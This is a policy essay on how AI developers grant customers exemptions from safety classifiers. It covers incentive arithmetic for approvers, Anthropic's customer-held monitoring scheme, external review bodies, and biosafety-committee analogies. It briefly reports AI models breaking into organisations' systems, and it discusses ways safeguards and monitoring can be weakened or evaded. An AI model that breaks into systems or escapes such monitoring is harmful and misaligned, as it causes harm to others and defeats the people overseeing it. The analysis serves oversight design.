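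The contract was the smaller part of the cost to Anthropic. The company's finance chief warned in a March court filing that the government's actions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, because other customers might also leave. Revenue still grew enormously, but nobody can tell how much more Anthropic would have earned without the dispute.

This is the clearest public case of a developer refusing a large customer, and, unusually, the person who refused is known. It is evidence that a big contract isn't always enough to make a company accept a customer's terms. However, Amodei was publicly defending two principles that many voters and employees care about. A reviewer who refuses a biology exemption to a drug company that is a valuable customer gets no such public support.

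The two limits were also narrower than the bans on Anthropic's help page, which cover all domestic surveillance and the design and use of weapons in general. Anthropic may therefore have been willing to negotiate terms well beyond the page's example, foreign intelligence analysis. Its version of Claude for classified networks runs without the biological classifiers, so if the contract had permitted all lawful uses, much would have depended on the model's training and the officials using it.

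### Customers who won't let Anthropic keep their data

Many banks, hospitals and law firms want zero data retention, and eligible customers can have it for older Claude models. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it required them to accept 30 days of storage instead. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one gets through, or spread an espionage campaign over many sessions.

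Anthropic knew that the rule would be unpopular. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that the company wrote at the time that the policy could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not follow, and it offers zero data retention to eligible customers on its most advanced models. It is also testing a method that would hide prompts from OpenAI even while its models process them.

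Many regulated companies accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the new models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that using them would have required the companies to notify their customers, rework contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive material. The companies objected more to Anthropic's staff reviewing the data than to the review itself.

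On 1 September Anthropic announced a compromise in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It opened the system as a public beta on 23 November. The customer keeps the 30 days of prompts and answers in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud provider, makes occasional 15-minute scans of the data, according to Metz. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case. These reports contain "neither prompts nor responses", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), but they identify the transcripts to look at. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's security team then reviews those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic gets an alert and some data about the case but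 can't read the conversations.

Under the June policy, a small group of approved Anthropic reviewers could read flagged conversations, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. Under the new system, the customer judges flagged conversations instead. This should work well for some kinds of misuse. A bank, for example, wants to know if someone has stolen its access key or an AI agent has broken into an internal database, and its staff can tell unusual activity from normal work better than an outsider could.

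The arrangement is weaker when an honest report would hurt the customer. Suppose the software flags a series of questions from Marlow Vaccines, the invented company from earlier sections, about making a virus more transmissible. Marlow's security team might find that a senior scientist had gone far beyond the approved project. Anthropic could end Marlow's access if the team reports this, but has no transcript to check if the team reports a false alarm instead. An attacker's front company would be investigating itself. Anthropic makes this less likely by restricting the system to eligible organisations, but the restriction again depends on how well someone vetted them.

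The risk is greater when a customer is also exempt from the classifiers, because monitoring is then one of the few protections left. According to Metz, the new system covers both Mythos and Fable. A Mythos customer that used it would have a model with fewer cyber blocks, and no one at Anthropic would be able to read the customer's conversations. Marlow would welcome the system because its lawyers would no longer need an exception to the storage rule.

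Anthropic made a larger concession in September, when it began letting eligible organisations use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ordinary zero data retention until the new system was ready. It later did the same for Fable 5.2. In June it had argued that it needed stored data to catch the most sophisticated misuse, but it gave up that data for these customers before it had a replacement. The terms in Anthropic's *Covered Models* limit the damage somewhat. The offer covers only a customer's internal business applications, the classifiers keep running, and Anthropic can withdraw the offer. Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts organisations that qualify, and others can ask to be considered through a form. The page does not specify who decides which organisations are eligible.

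More than 100 customers helped design the system, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Eight members of a financial-sector security group worked on who would hold the data and when a human could look at it. One participating bank wrote that the result was "exactly what we asked for". Help Net Security points out that this feedback came from a self-selected group of large buyers. Its members all had an interest in keeping Anthropic's staff away from the data, and none represented the people whom an undetected attack would harm.

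This was a partial concession, because Anthropic kept the 30-day record and the automated scans. The new system can detect more than was possible under the zero data retention these customers had before June, but it gives Anthropic less information and the customer more control than the policy Anthropic chose in June on safety grounds.

### How much the largest customers are worth

Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times as much as a year earlier, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* reports that its annualised revenue had reached $81 billion by the end of October. Its shares began trading on 19 November. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to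 Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Seven technology companies, several of them also Anthropic's business partners, agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares but may do so in 2027.

To sell shares to the public, Anthropic had to publish a prospectus describing the risks to its business. It wrote that it expected to keep earning "a significant portion of our revenue from a limited number of customers", as quoted in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. In 2025 its two largest customers each provided 12% of revenue. In the first nine months of 2026 the five largest together provided about a quarter, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each, and none provided more than 10%.

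A further 1,900 or so customers each brought in at least $1 million over a year, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Losing a $1 million customer would reduce the company's revenue for that year by only about 0.003%, but it would matter to the account manager responsible for the contract. Pressure to grant an ordinary exemption is therefore likely to come from individual sales staff, while a request from one of the five largest customers could worry the chief executive.

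About 48% of Anthropic's 2026 revenue came through its cloud partners, whose sales teams deal with many of these customers. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) quotes a warning in the prospectus that depending on so few partners and suppliers "could give rise to conflicts of interest". The warning concerned Anthropic's access to computing power, not its decisions about safeguards.

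Shareholders could also apply pressure, but they can't easily take control. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic's founders together hold a share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would not bend "to either business or political pressure", and the founders have enough votes to keep that promise if they want to.

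Sales staff have a documented role in exemptions. Microsoft requires most applicants to have an account team, and Anthropic tells customers to contact theirs about models with limited availability. Neither company states on its page that the account team has a vote on the application. Anthropic's sales staff can earn commissions. If a customer won't renew without an exemption, a commission on the renewal creates the same conflict of interest as a payment for the exemption would.

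### Who would approve too much, and who too little

A simple model shows how these incentives could affect decisions. Suppose an approver gains G by approving an application and loses L if the applicant later misuses the model. If the probability of misuse is p, the expected result of approving is G − pL. A self-interested approver says yes whenever that is positive, which means whenever p is below G/L. **All the amounts in this table are invented.**

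| Whose gains and losses | Gain from approval | Loss from misuse | Approves if the chance of misuse is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $10 million | $50 billion | 0.02% |
| The firm | $2 million | $500 million | 0.4% |
| A salesperson | $100,000 | $1 million | 10% |
| A reviewer who gets almost no credit | $100 | $1 million | 0.01% |

Society's row includes everyone's gains and losses, so its threshold of 0.02%, or one in 5,000, is the right one in this example. The firm would accept applicants up to 20 times as risky, because it receives a fifth of the benefit, through customer payments, but bears only a hundredth of the harm, since most of the victims are strangers. The salesperson would accept applicants up to 500 times as risky, because the commission is large and arrives soon, while the most a salesperson can lose is a job and perhaps a career, however many people are hurt.

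The reviewer risks the same career loss as the salesperson but gains almost nothing from a successful approval, so the reviewer turns away some applicants who deserve access. Suppose Marlow Vaccines has a 0.015% chance of misusing the model or losing control of it. Approving Marlow would be worth $2.5 million to society on average, since the $10 million gain exceeds the expected harm of $7.5 million. But the reviewer would refuse, because approval would bring a gain of $100 and an expected loss of $150. Suppose another applicant has a 5% chance of misuse. Approval would cost society almost $2.5 billion on average, and even the firm would expect to lose money, but the salesperson would still expect to come out $50,000 ahead.

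An approver who gets a larger share of the benefit than of the harm will approve too much, even if both shares are tiny. Correcting a reviewer's incentives is also delicate, and a company that rewarded its reviewers for fast approvals could easily overcorrect. With these numbers, $200 of credit for each approval would produce exactly the right threshold, but $1,000 would make the reviewer five times too lenient.

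A very large customer makes the firm's bias worse. If 1% of the revenue from an average top-five Anthropic customer depended on an exemption, the firm would gain about $17 million by granting it. If misuse would still cost the firm $500 million, it would accept a 3.4% chance of misuse. The exemption might also do more good at a large company, but it would have to be worth $1.7 billion to society to justify that much risk.

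Approvers can't tell from a laboratory's application whether the chance of misuse is 0.01% or 0.02%. This probably gives incentives more influence, because an approver who is unsure can sincerely settle on whichever estimate suits them.

### Do reputation and liability solve the problem?

A company might reply that $500 million is far too low, because if terrorists killed thousands of people with Claude's help, customers would leave, regulators would step in and victims would sue. On this view, a developer already has enough reason to be as careful as the public would like.

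The reply is stronger than it may first appear. The firm's threshold on the $2 million contract would match society's if misuse cost the firm $10 billion. That is less than 1% of Anthropic's value at the offer price, and a mass killing traced to its model would surely cost it more.

But if the loss is a fall in the company's value, the gain should include any rise in it. At the offer price, investors were paying about $18.50 for each dollar of annualised revenue, so a contract worth $2 million a year would add about $37 million to the company's value. If an attack traced to an exemption would wipe out 10% of the company's value, or $150 billion, the firm's threshold would be about 0.025%, very close to society's. If the attack had only a one in ten chance of being traced to the exemption, the threshold would rise to about 0.25%, which is 12 times too lenient.

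Tracing harm to an exemption could be hard. Anthropic took eleven months to notice that its own contractors were using unblocked models. Customers hold the transcripts under the company's new monitoring system. A weapons project would probably also draw on textbooks, colleagues and other AI models, so victims who sued would have to show that the exempted model made a difference. OpenAI's cyber terms shift some of the cost of such lawsuits onto the customer. Courts cannot collect more than a company owns, which weakens liability most for the largest disasters.

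Events in 2026 give the reply mixed support. Investors did not seem much troubled by safeguard failures without known victims. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into real organisations' systems, and in August that its contractors had used unblocked models, yet in November it sold its shares above its initial price range. Customers, however, complained about the stricter data policy. In his commentary on the prospectus, thezvi lists Fable's data retention problems among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter. At least with these buyers, a reputation for strict safeguards was a disadvantage.

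Governments give AI companies a stronger reason for caution. After the order against Fable and Mythos, Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate over its next release for fear of losing billions in revenue the same way. Anthropic has also put security ahead of other work. It says that in 2026 it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, paused development of most new features and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. Much of this happened before the July disclosures, so fear of bad publicity can't fully explain it. But these changes concerned Anthropic's own systems, where no customer was asking for weaker security.

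Even a company whose interests matched society's would have to align its staff's interests with its own. Shares in the company help a little. Suppose the reviewer owns $5 million of Anthropic stock. By the same arithmetic, the $2 million contract would add about $120 to the value of that stake, while the attack would take $500,000 off it. If the attack were sure to be traced, the reviewer's threshold would rise from 0.01% to about 0.015%, closer to society's. The same stake would lower the salesperson's threshold only from 10% to 6.7%, because the commission is so large. To bring the threshold down to 0.02% with a $100,000 commission, the salesperson would have to stand to lose $500 million. No employer can impose such a penalty, so it has to keep people on commission out of the decision.

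## Outside review of exemption decisions

Even if salespeople have no part in the decision, the people who make it work for a company that profits from approval. Someone outside the company could check their work, but as of December 2026 no outside body is known to routinely examine individual exemptions that Anthropic or OpenAI has granted.

Several outsiders examine things related to exemption decisions, such as risk reports or the models themselves. Some are embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Others will conduct reviews under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that six AI companies signed in September 2026.

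| Outside check | Can it see individual exemptions? | Can it overturn them? | Who appoints and pays the reviewer? | Is the result published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review requested by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only if Anthropic agrees to show them | No | Anthropic selects and the Trust approves; payer not specified | Can be public or private |
| METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 report | No, it covered automated research | No | Anthropic and METR agreed on it; payment not stated | Yes, though Anthropic could have vetoed it |
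| Anthropic's annual procedural review | Possibly | No | Anthropic commissions it | No promise to publish |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Possibly | No | Anthropic chooses them and pays Accenture; nonprofits may pay their own way | METR will publish; new firms need Anthropic's approval |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Unclear | No | OpenAI chooses them; payer unclear | OpenAI can redact confidential material |
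| External auditor under the White House accord | Not specified | No | The company | Not required |
| Board committee under the accord | If it asks | Yes, through the board's authority over management | The company | Not required |
| EU AI Office | On request | Not one by one, but the Commission can demand stronger safeguards | Public officials | Not normally |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Not routinely | No | State officials enforce them; Illinois adds auditors from 2028 | Safety frameworks are, exemptions are not |
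| British and American testing institutes | No, they test models and safeguards | No | Governments | Sometimes |

The US Commerce Department is the only outsider known to have overturned exemptions. Its export order cut off every Mythos partner in June, but the department did not rule on individual partners, so the order was hardly a review.

### The Trust's power to call in reviewers

On 29 April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the Trust can request a review of a whole report or of particular sections. Anthropic proposes the reviewers after consulting its board. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers must not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic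 also wants reviewers whose income does not depend entirely on AI developers.

The reviewer gets the report with only the redactions the law requires, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers must not disclose confidential information, but they can publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

These are good rules for reviewing a report, but they do not give reviewers access to the records behind it. A reviewer of the February report's weapons sections would probably have seen the redacted part of the exemption criteria. The reviewer would have had to ask to see an actual application, and Anthropic says only that it expects to "invest some time" in answering follow-up questions.

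Unless the Trust requests a review, Anthropic has to commission one only if one of its models can automate AI research to a very high degree and the public version of the report leaves out so much that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. Exempting another 10,000 biologists would not trigger a review, however much of the reasoning Anthropic redacted. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asks why a company would ever not want external review, and relays Anthropic's answer that such reviews are high-stakes and experimental. That was a fair reason for caution in February, but it became weaker once METR had completed a review.

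Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, and The Next Web both noted that the Trust did not use its power for the August report, although the contractor gap made the case for outside review of the weapons sections unusually strong. Neither account gives the Trust's reasons. The Trust had held the power for less than four months and may have thought that few organisations were ready to do the work.

Anthropic also promises to have a third party review, roughly once a year, whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could check whether the Responsible Scaling Officer had examined the contract with the large life sciences customer. But the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer would not assess whether exempting up to 10,000 people there was wise.

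### What METR examined, and what it left out

METR's work on the February report is the best evidence of what an outside reviewer can find. METR examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes how a small team received non-public material starting on 6 March and questioned Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel.

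Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. One question was whether the model could, with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so it covered estimates of both 1% and 49%. Five people first gave a less sceptical answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

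METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, but still agreed that the risk was very low because its own tests and months of public use supported that assessment. It expected Anthropic to correct the claim about the survey.

Nobody could have discovered the missing answer by reading the public report. Anthropic's claims about exemptions, including how careful the vetting is and whether each exempted employee needs access, also rest on internal evidence. No outsider has been able to test those claims in the same way. METR noted that it had not reviewed the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons and that it lacks expertise in those fields.

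Nobody appears to have published an outside review of the weapons sections of either the February or the August report. An outsider may have commented privately, since Anthropic says it will usually seek feedback on drafts from trusted external parties. Private comments could have improved either report, but they give the public no reason to trust it more.

METR was also not fully independent, because Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review. METR hopes to limit this power in future to redacting sensitive details. Anthropic redacted nothing and the published review was critical, so the veto power did no visible harm. But METR could not have known this in advance, and a less established reviewer might have softened its criticism to get published.

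The review also took about two months. METR posted it on 8 May, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that the review did not cover. A review of exemptions would take longer to become outdated, because the vetting process probably changes more slowly than the models.

### What the laws require

None of the four relevant sets of rules explicitly requires developers to show anyone a log of exemptions. A regulator or auditor might still be able to see one, depending on how broadly they read general duties to manage risk and keep records.

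The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closest to requiring a log. The code is voluntary, but signing it is a way to show compliance with the AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have signed. Its chapter on safety lists "limiting API access to vetted users" among the measures a developer might use to reduce severe risks. Signatories are expected to assign responsibility for risk at each level of the company and to arrange "internal and, as appropriate, external assurance" that their measures are adequate. They must also document the "key decisions" they make in managing these risks, and the EU's AI Office can request the documentation.

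A developer's rules for granting exemptions are surely a key decision under that wording, and approving 10,000 users at one company probably is too. A routine approval of one small laboratory probably isn't, so a developer could comply without recording the reasons for it. The code also calls for independent external evaluators, but only to test models. If the European Commission found a serious risk, it could demand stronger safeguards or restrict the model. Either measure would affect exempted customers, but the Commission would not be ruling on any individual exemption.

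California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes" and how the developer uses third parties to assess whether its safeguards work. The law doesn't require third-party assessment of any particular safeguard, and it doesn't mention exemptions from safeguards.

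An exemption log could still become evidence. The law forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own framework. If a developer's framework promised to vet every exempted user and the state's attorney general suspected that the developer wasn't doing so, the log would be the obvious document to demand. But a developer that promised nothing about exemptions would have no promise to break, so the law gives companies some reason to keep their frameworks vague on this subject.

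New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's approach. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large AI developers, and requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A specialist office might take more interest in exemption records than an attorney general with many other industries to police. Misusing an exemption could also lead to an incident report, but the harm might already have happened by then.

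Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. An audit is more promising than a duty to publish, because someone has to look at records even when nothing has gone wrong. But an auditor checking a developer against its own framework would need to sample exemption files only if the framework promised vetting.

Anthropic's recommendations for federal legislation go further than these state laws in some respects. Anthropic (2026) wrote that "Self-assessment is not enough" and called for independent evaluators with access to unredacted risk reports. The proposal would also require outside parties that receive models with reduced safeguards to protect those models against theft and misuse by insiders, a rule that would cover many exempted customers. But Anthropic's list of what evaluators should receive does not include customer records, so the proposal would regulate how customers protect these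 models more closely than how developers grant exemptions.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise. This is the voluntary measure most likely to open exemption decisions to outside review, because evaluators with employee-level access might be able to read the exemption files and speak to the people who wrote them.

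Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that access matters. Many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, for example on whether its monitors cover every deployment. Anthropic's contractor gap was a failure of this kind, and testing the finished model would not have revealed it. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the contractor case supports it.

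Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, a large consultancy. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The evaluators' tasks include testing model safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what evaluators may see, how they should report or who should fund them.

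Accenture has its own conflicts of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture also helps companies in many industries use AI, so it could end up reviewing an exemption granted to one of its clients or to a client's rival.

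METR has fewer such ties. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a nonprofit specialising in biological risks, as an evaluator. SecureBio would be a natural choice to review biology exemptions, since METR says it lacks expertise in biology. It is unclear whether either organisation will review these exemptions.

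Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' reports as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. If Accenture counts as new, the evaluator with the closest commercial ties would also have the least freedom to criticise. OpenAI said that it does not seek approval over whole reports, but that it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

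Customer names are likely to count as confidential at either company. An evaluator might therefore be allowed to report that a developer's vetting is weak but not to name the customer whose case shows it. This would usually be acceptable, because the public needs to know how often the vetting fails more than it needs the customers' names.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. This matters for exemptions because an assessor with an employee's access might come across an odd approval while looking for something else, but one with a defined research project sees only what the project needs.

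### The White House accord

Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the accord on 29 September. Each promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, so an auditor could reasonably ask who is exempt from them. But National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord is not legally binding and doesn't set standards for what auditors must test.

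By December most of this was still a plan. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first meeting of their board committees by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also have until 31 January to put minimum standards for internal controls in place, so an auditor could start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against. The control the White House described in most detail concerns models that unexpectedly break into computer systems. An auditor who follows that emphasis would spend more time on unexpected model behavior than on the people the companies have chosen to trust.

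The board committee has the most power of any check in the table because a company's directors can order its managers to withdraw an exemption. But directors are also legally responsible to shareholders, who profit when a large customer stays, so the committee is not fully independent. Its usefulness also depends on the information it receives. If the auditor reports only that a vetting procedure exists, the committee will have no reason to ask about any particular customer.

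### Government testing

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test advanced models, often before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described how the two bodies had found ways around their safeguards, which the companies then fixed.

The institutes have the expertise in weapons and hacking that METR lacks, and no developer pays their staff. But they test how hard it is to get past a classifier, which exempted users don't need to do. An institute could find no weakness in the classifiers without learning whether the developer should have exempted a particular laboratory.

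Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the voluntary government scrutiny that the president ordered in June 2026. This scrutiny takes place before a model's public release, so it would not cover an exemption granted six months later. If the developer agreed, either institute could test these later decisions by submitting an application from an invented company. The institute's staff would have no commercial reason to be lenient with the developer.

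### Would reviewing a sample be enough?

The simplest outside check would be for outsiders to approve every exemption before it takes effect. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have argued publicly against this specific check, but their reasons for limiting other kinds of outside access and their targets for handling applications suggest three objections.

Outside approval would be slow. A committee that met once a month could not match Anthropic's two-day target for its lowest cyber tier. Customers would also object to outsiders reading their applications, which may describe unpublished research or a company's security weaknesses. The files could also be dangerous, because an attacker with a complete set would know which organisations have unblocked models and therefore whose access keys are worth stealing.

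These objections to sending every application to a committee are reasonable, but they are much weaker against having an outsider read a random sample of finished decisions. Such a review would not delay anyone, because the decisions would already have been made. The reviewer could read the files on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement, with customers' names replaced by codes except where identity matters to the judgement. Most of each file would concern the applicant's legitimacy and the approver's reasoning, so the reviewer would seldom need to see what the model had told the customer about a pathogen.

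A reviewer can detect a careless process from a fairly small sample. If a share b of approvals is bad and the reviewer reads n files chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one bad approval is about 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ. With 60 files, that is about 95% if one approval in 20 is bad and about 45% if one in 100 is. Raising that 45% to 95% would take about 300 files. At two hours a file, one person could read 60 files in three weeks, a small expense for a company that plans to spend $1 billion on evaluation.

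The formula holds only if the reviewer recognises a bad approval on reading the file. A skilled impostor's file looks good, so the reviewer may miss it as the approver did. If one approval in 20 were bad and the reviewer recognised only half of the bad ones, the chance of finding one among 60 files would fall from 95% to 78%. The reviewer could catch more by checking some facts afresh, for example by telephoning the laboratory on a number not taken from the file.

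The reviewer should read every exception to the written criteria and every approval that reversed an earlier refusal. These cases matter most because commercial pressure is most likely to have influenced them, and a purely random sample could miss them. The reviewer should also read a sample of refusals, because criticism of unjustified refusals would give over-cautious approvers a reason to be fairer.

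A developer's log can't include exemptions that nobody knew they were granting, such as those for Anthropic's contractors. The reviewer would therefore also need a software-generated list of every account and platform running without classifiers. Comparing the two lists would have exposed the contractor gap at the first review, because tens of thousands of people would have had unblocked access with no matching approval.

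Sampling does not fully answer the objection about speed, because a late review can find a bad approval only after the customer has had access. If reviews were quarterly, an attacker approved just after one could work for three months before anyone outside looked at the file, which could be long enough under Anthropic's threat model for biological weapons. Sampling can show whether approvers are generally careful and can make them more careful, but it can't be relied on to stop one determined impostor.

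An outsider should therefore review the few very large approvals before access begins. This need not delay access much, because a contract covering thousands of users is likely to take weeks to negotiate anyway, and a reviewer could read one file in that time.

A developer that chose its own reviewer could still pick a lenient one. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers. No such system exists yet, but Anthropic could have its exemption decisions reviewed without one. The Trust can already request a private review of the weapons sections of the next risk report and reject any reviewer it considers too close to the company. Anthropic would only have to agree to show that reviewer the exemption files.

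## How biosafety committees and export licensing separate approver from beneficiary

Universities and exporters faced this conflict of interest long before AI companies did. In the United States, biosafety committees at research institutions approve much of the work on genetically modified microbes, and the federal government licenses exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Neither system lets applicants approve their own requests. But a biosafety committee belongs to the applicant's employer, which also benefits when the research goes ahead, whereas an exporter needs approval from officials outside the company.

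### Who sits on a biosafety committee

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, requires the institutions it supports to follow its guidelines on modified genetic material. Each institution must set up a biosafety committee of at least five people. The committee assesses a project's containment (the equipment and working practices that keep a microbe in the laboratory), facilities and staff training. Scientists need the committee's approval before starting riskier experiments.

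Two rules limit the influence of people who would benefit. At least two committee members "shall not be affiliated with the institution" and must represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment, as local public health officials would. No member may help review or approve a project in which he or she "has been or expects to be engaged or has a direct financial interest", though the member may still answer the committee's questions.

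At an AI developer, the second rule would exclude an account manager who earns a commission on the applicant's contract, but it would not clearly exclude a product manager whose promotion depends on overall usage. Universities have the same problem. A professor usually has no direct financial interest in a colleague's grant, but the university wants the money, and the professor may soon need the colleague's approval for another project. On a committee of the minimum size, employees can outnumber outsiders by three to two. The institution also sets the committee's procedures.

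Some universities have added their own rules. Under Mississippi State University's procedure, *IBC Member or Consultant Conflict of Interest* (Cox, 2009), the committee's chair decides whether a member has a conflict, and the vice-chair takes over the meeting if the chair has one. The University of Oklahoma Health Sciences Center's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2013) also covers the interests of members' partners and dependent children, and it covers members who will be co-authors of the research.

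The paperwork makes it hard to tell how independent the committees are in practice. Institutions' annual reports to NIH must list the members and their backgrounds, but don't have to include how many projects the committee refused. Outsiders can now learn more, because NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* requires institutions to post the minutes of every committee meeting held since 1 June 2025. Even so, a committee that never refused a project could be lax or good at getting scientists to fix their plans before the vote. A more informative measure would be how often committees required stronger containment than the scientist had proposed.

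### When a committee wants to loosen a safeguard

Lowering a project's containment level is the closest thing in biosafety to switching off a classifier, since it lets people the committee trusts work without a standard protection. In a table comparing current and proposed rules, NIH (2026) states that committees must get its approval before lowering containment. The institution can therefore approve ordinary work itself but needs outside approval for exceptions. AI developers publish fewer rules for exceptions than for any other decisions.

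NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a broader biosafety policy. Comments were due by 19 October, and the current guidelines apply until NIH finishes the new policy. Under the draft, NIH would still decide initial requests to lower containment for the two most dangerous classes of microbe. Committees could then follow those precedents without asking NIH again, and could lower containment for a less dangerous class without asking NIH first.

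The draft would also let one or a few members approve some lower-risk research on the committee's behalf, which the current rules forbid. An AI developer with thousands of applications would need a similar arrangement. NIH sorts research by how dangerous the material is, not by the laboratory's prestige. A developer that followed this example would choose which applications go to the full committee based on how dangerous the capabilities unlocked by the exemption are, regardless of the size of the customer's contract.

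According to *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy*, a summary by the research-training provider CITI Program, the draft keeps the two outside members and would require each institution to maintain a current list of committee members on its website. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publicly names the team that approves exemptions or its members.

### Review of dangerous pathogen research

Committees that check containment are not well placed to judge whether an experiment should happen at all. The US government has a separate process for research that could make a pathogen more dangerous, and it changed that process twice in fifteen months. In May 2025 an executive order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which might help a pathogen spread more easily or resist a vaccine. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) replaced its 2024 policy on dual-use pathogens with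 one that prohibits such funding. Projects that only might produce these results can still get federal money, but they have to go through several reviews:

1. The scientist states in writing whether the project might qualify as dangerous gain-of-function research.
2. If it might, the scientist and a panel at the institution write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits.
3. If a federal agency is considering funding the project, they write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks.
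4. An independent review body, which serves the whole government, reads these documents and makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable.
5. The agency decides whether to fund the project.

The institution's panel must have at least five members, none with a conflict of interest in the research under review. But the policy only encourages institutions to include local community members, so the panel could consist entirely of employees. The review body is more independent. It must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts, and report publicly each year on its recommendations. It is still not independent of the government, because the agencies that fund research set it up and some of its members are officials.

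The main weakness is that the applicant helps to write the risk assessment. The review body can ask for more information, but it comes from the same scientist and panel. An AI developer depends on its applicants for information in much the same way. If Marlow Vaccines, the invented company from earlier sections, describes its own biosafety controls on the form, an impartial approver could still make the wrong decision.

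The policy partly addresses dishonest answers by allowing, but not requiring, audits. Each year the review body may randomly check up to 25% of the statements in which scientists said their work was not potentially dangerous. An institution can lose its federal research funding for up to five years over a false statement. If a laboratory made four false statements in a year and the body checked the full 25%, it would have about a 68% chance of picking at least one, though it would still have to recognise the statement as false.

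These audits look at projects that would otherwise never have reached a reviewer. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be checking users who supposedly have no exemption, as Anthropic's contractors did.

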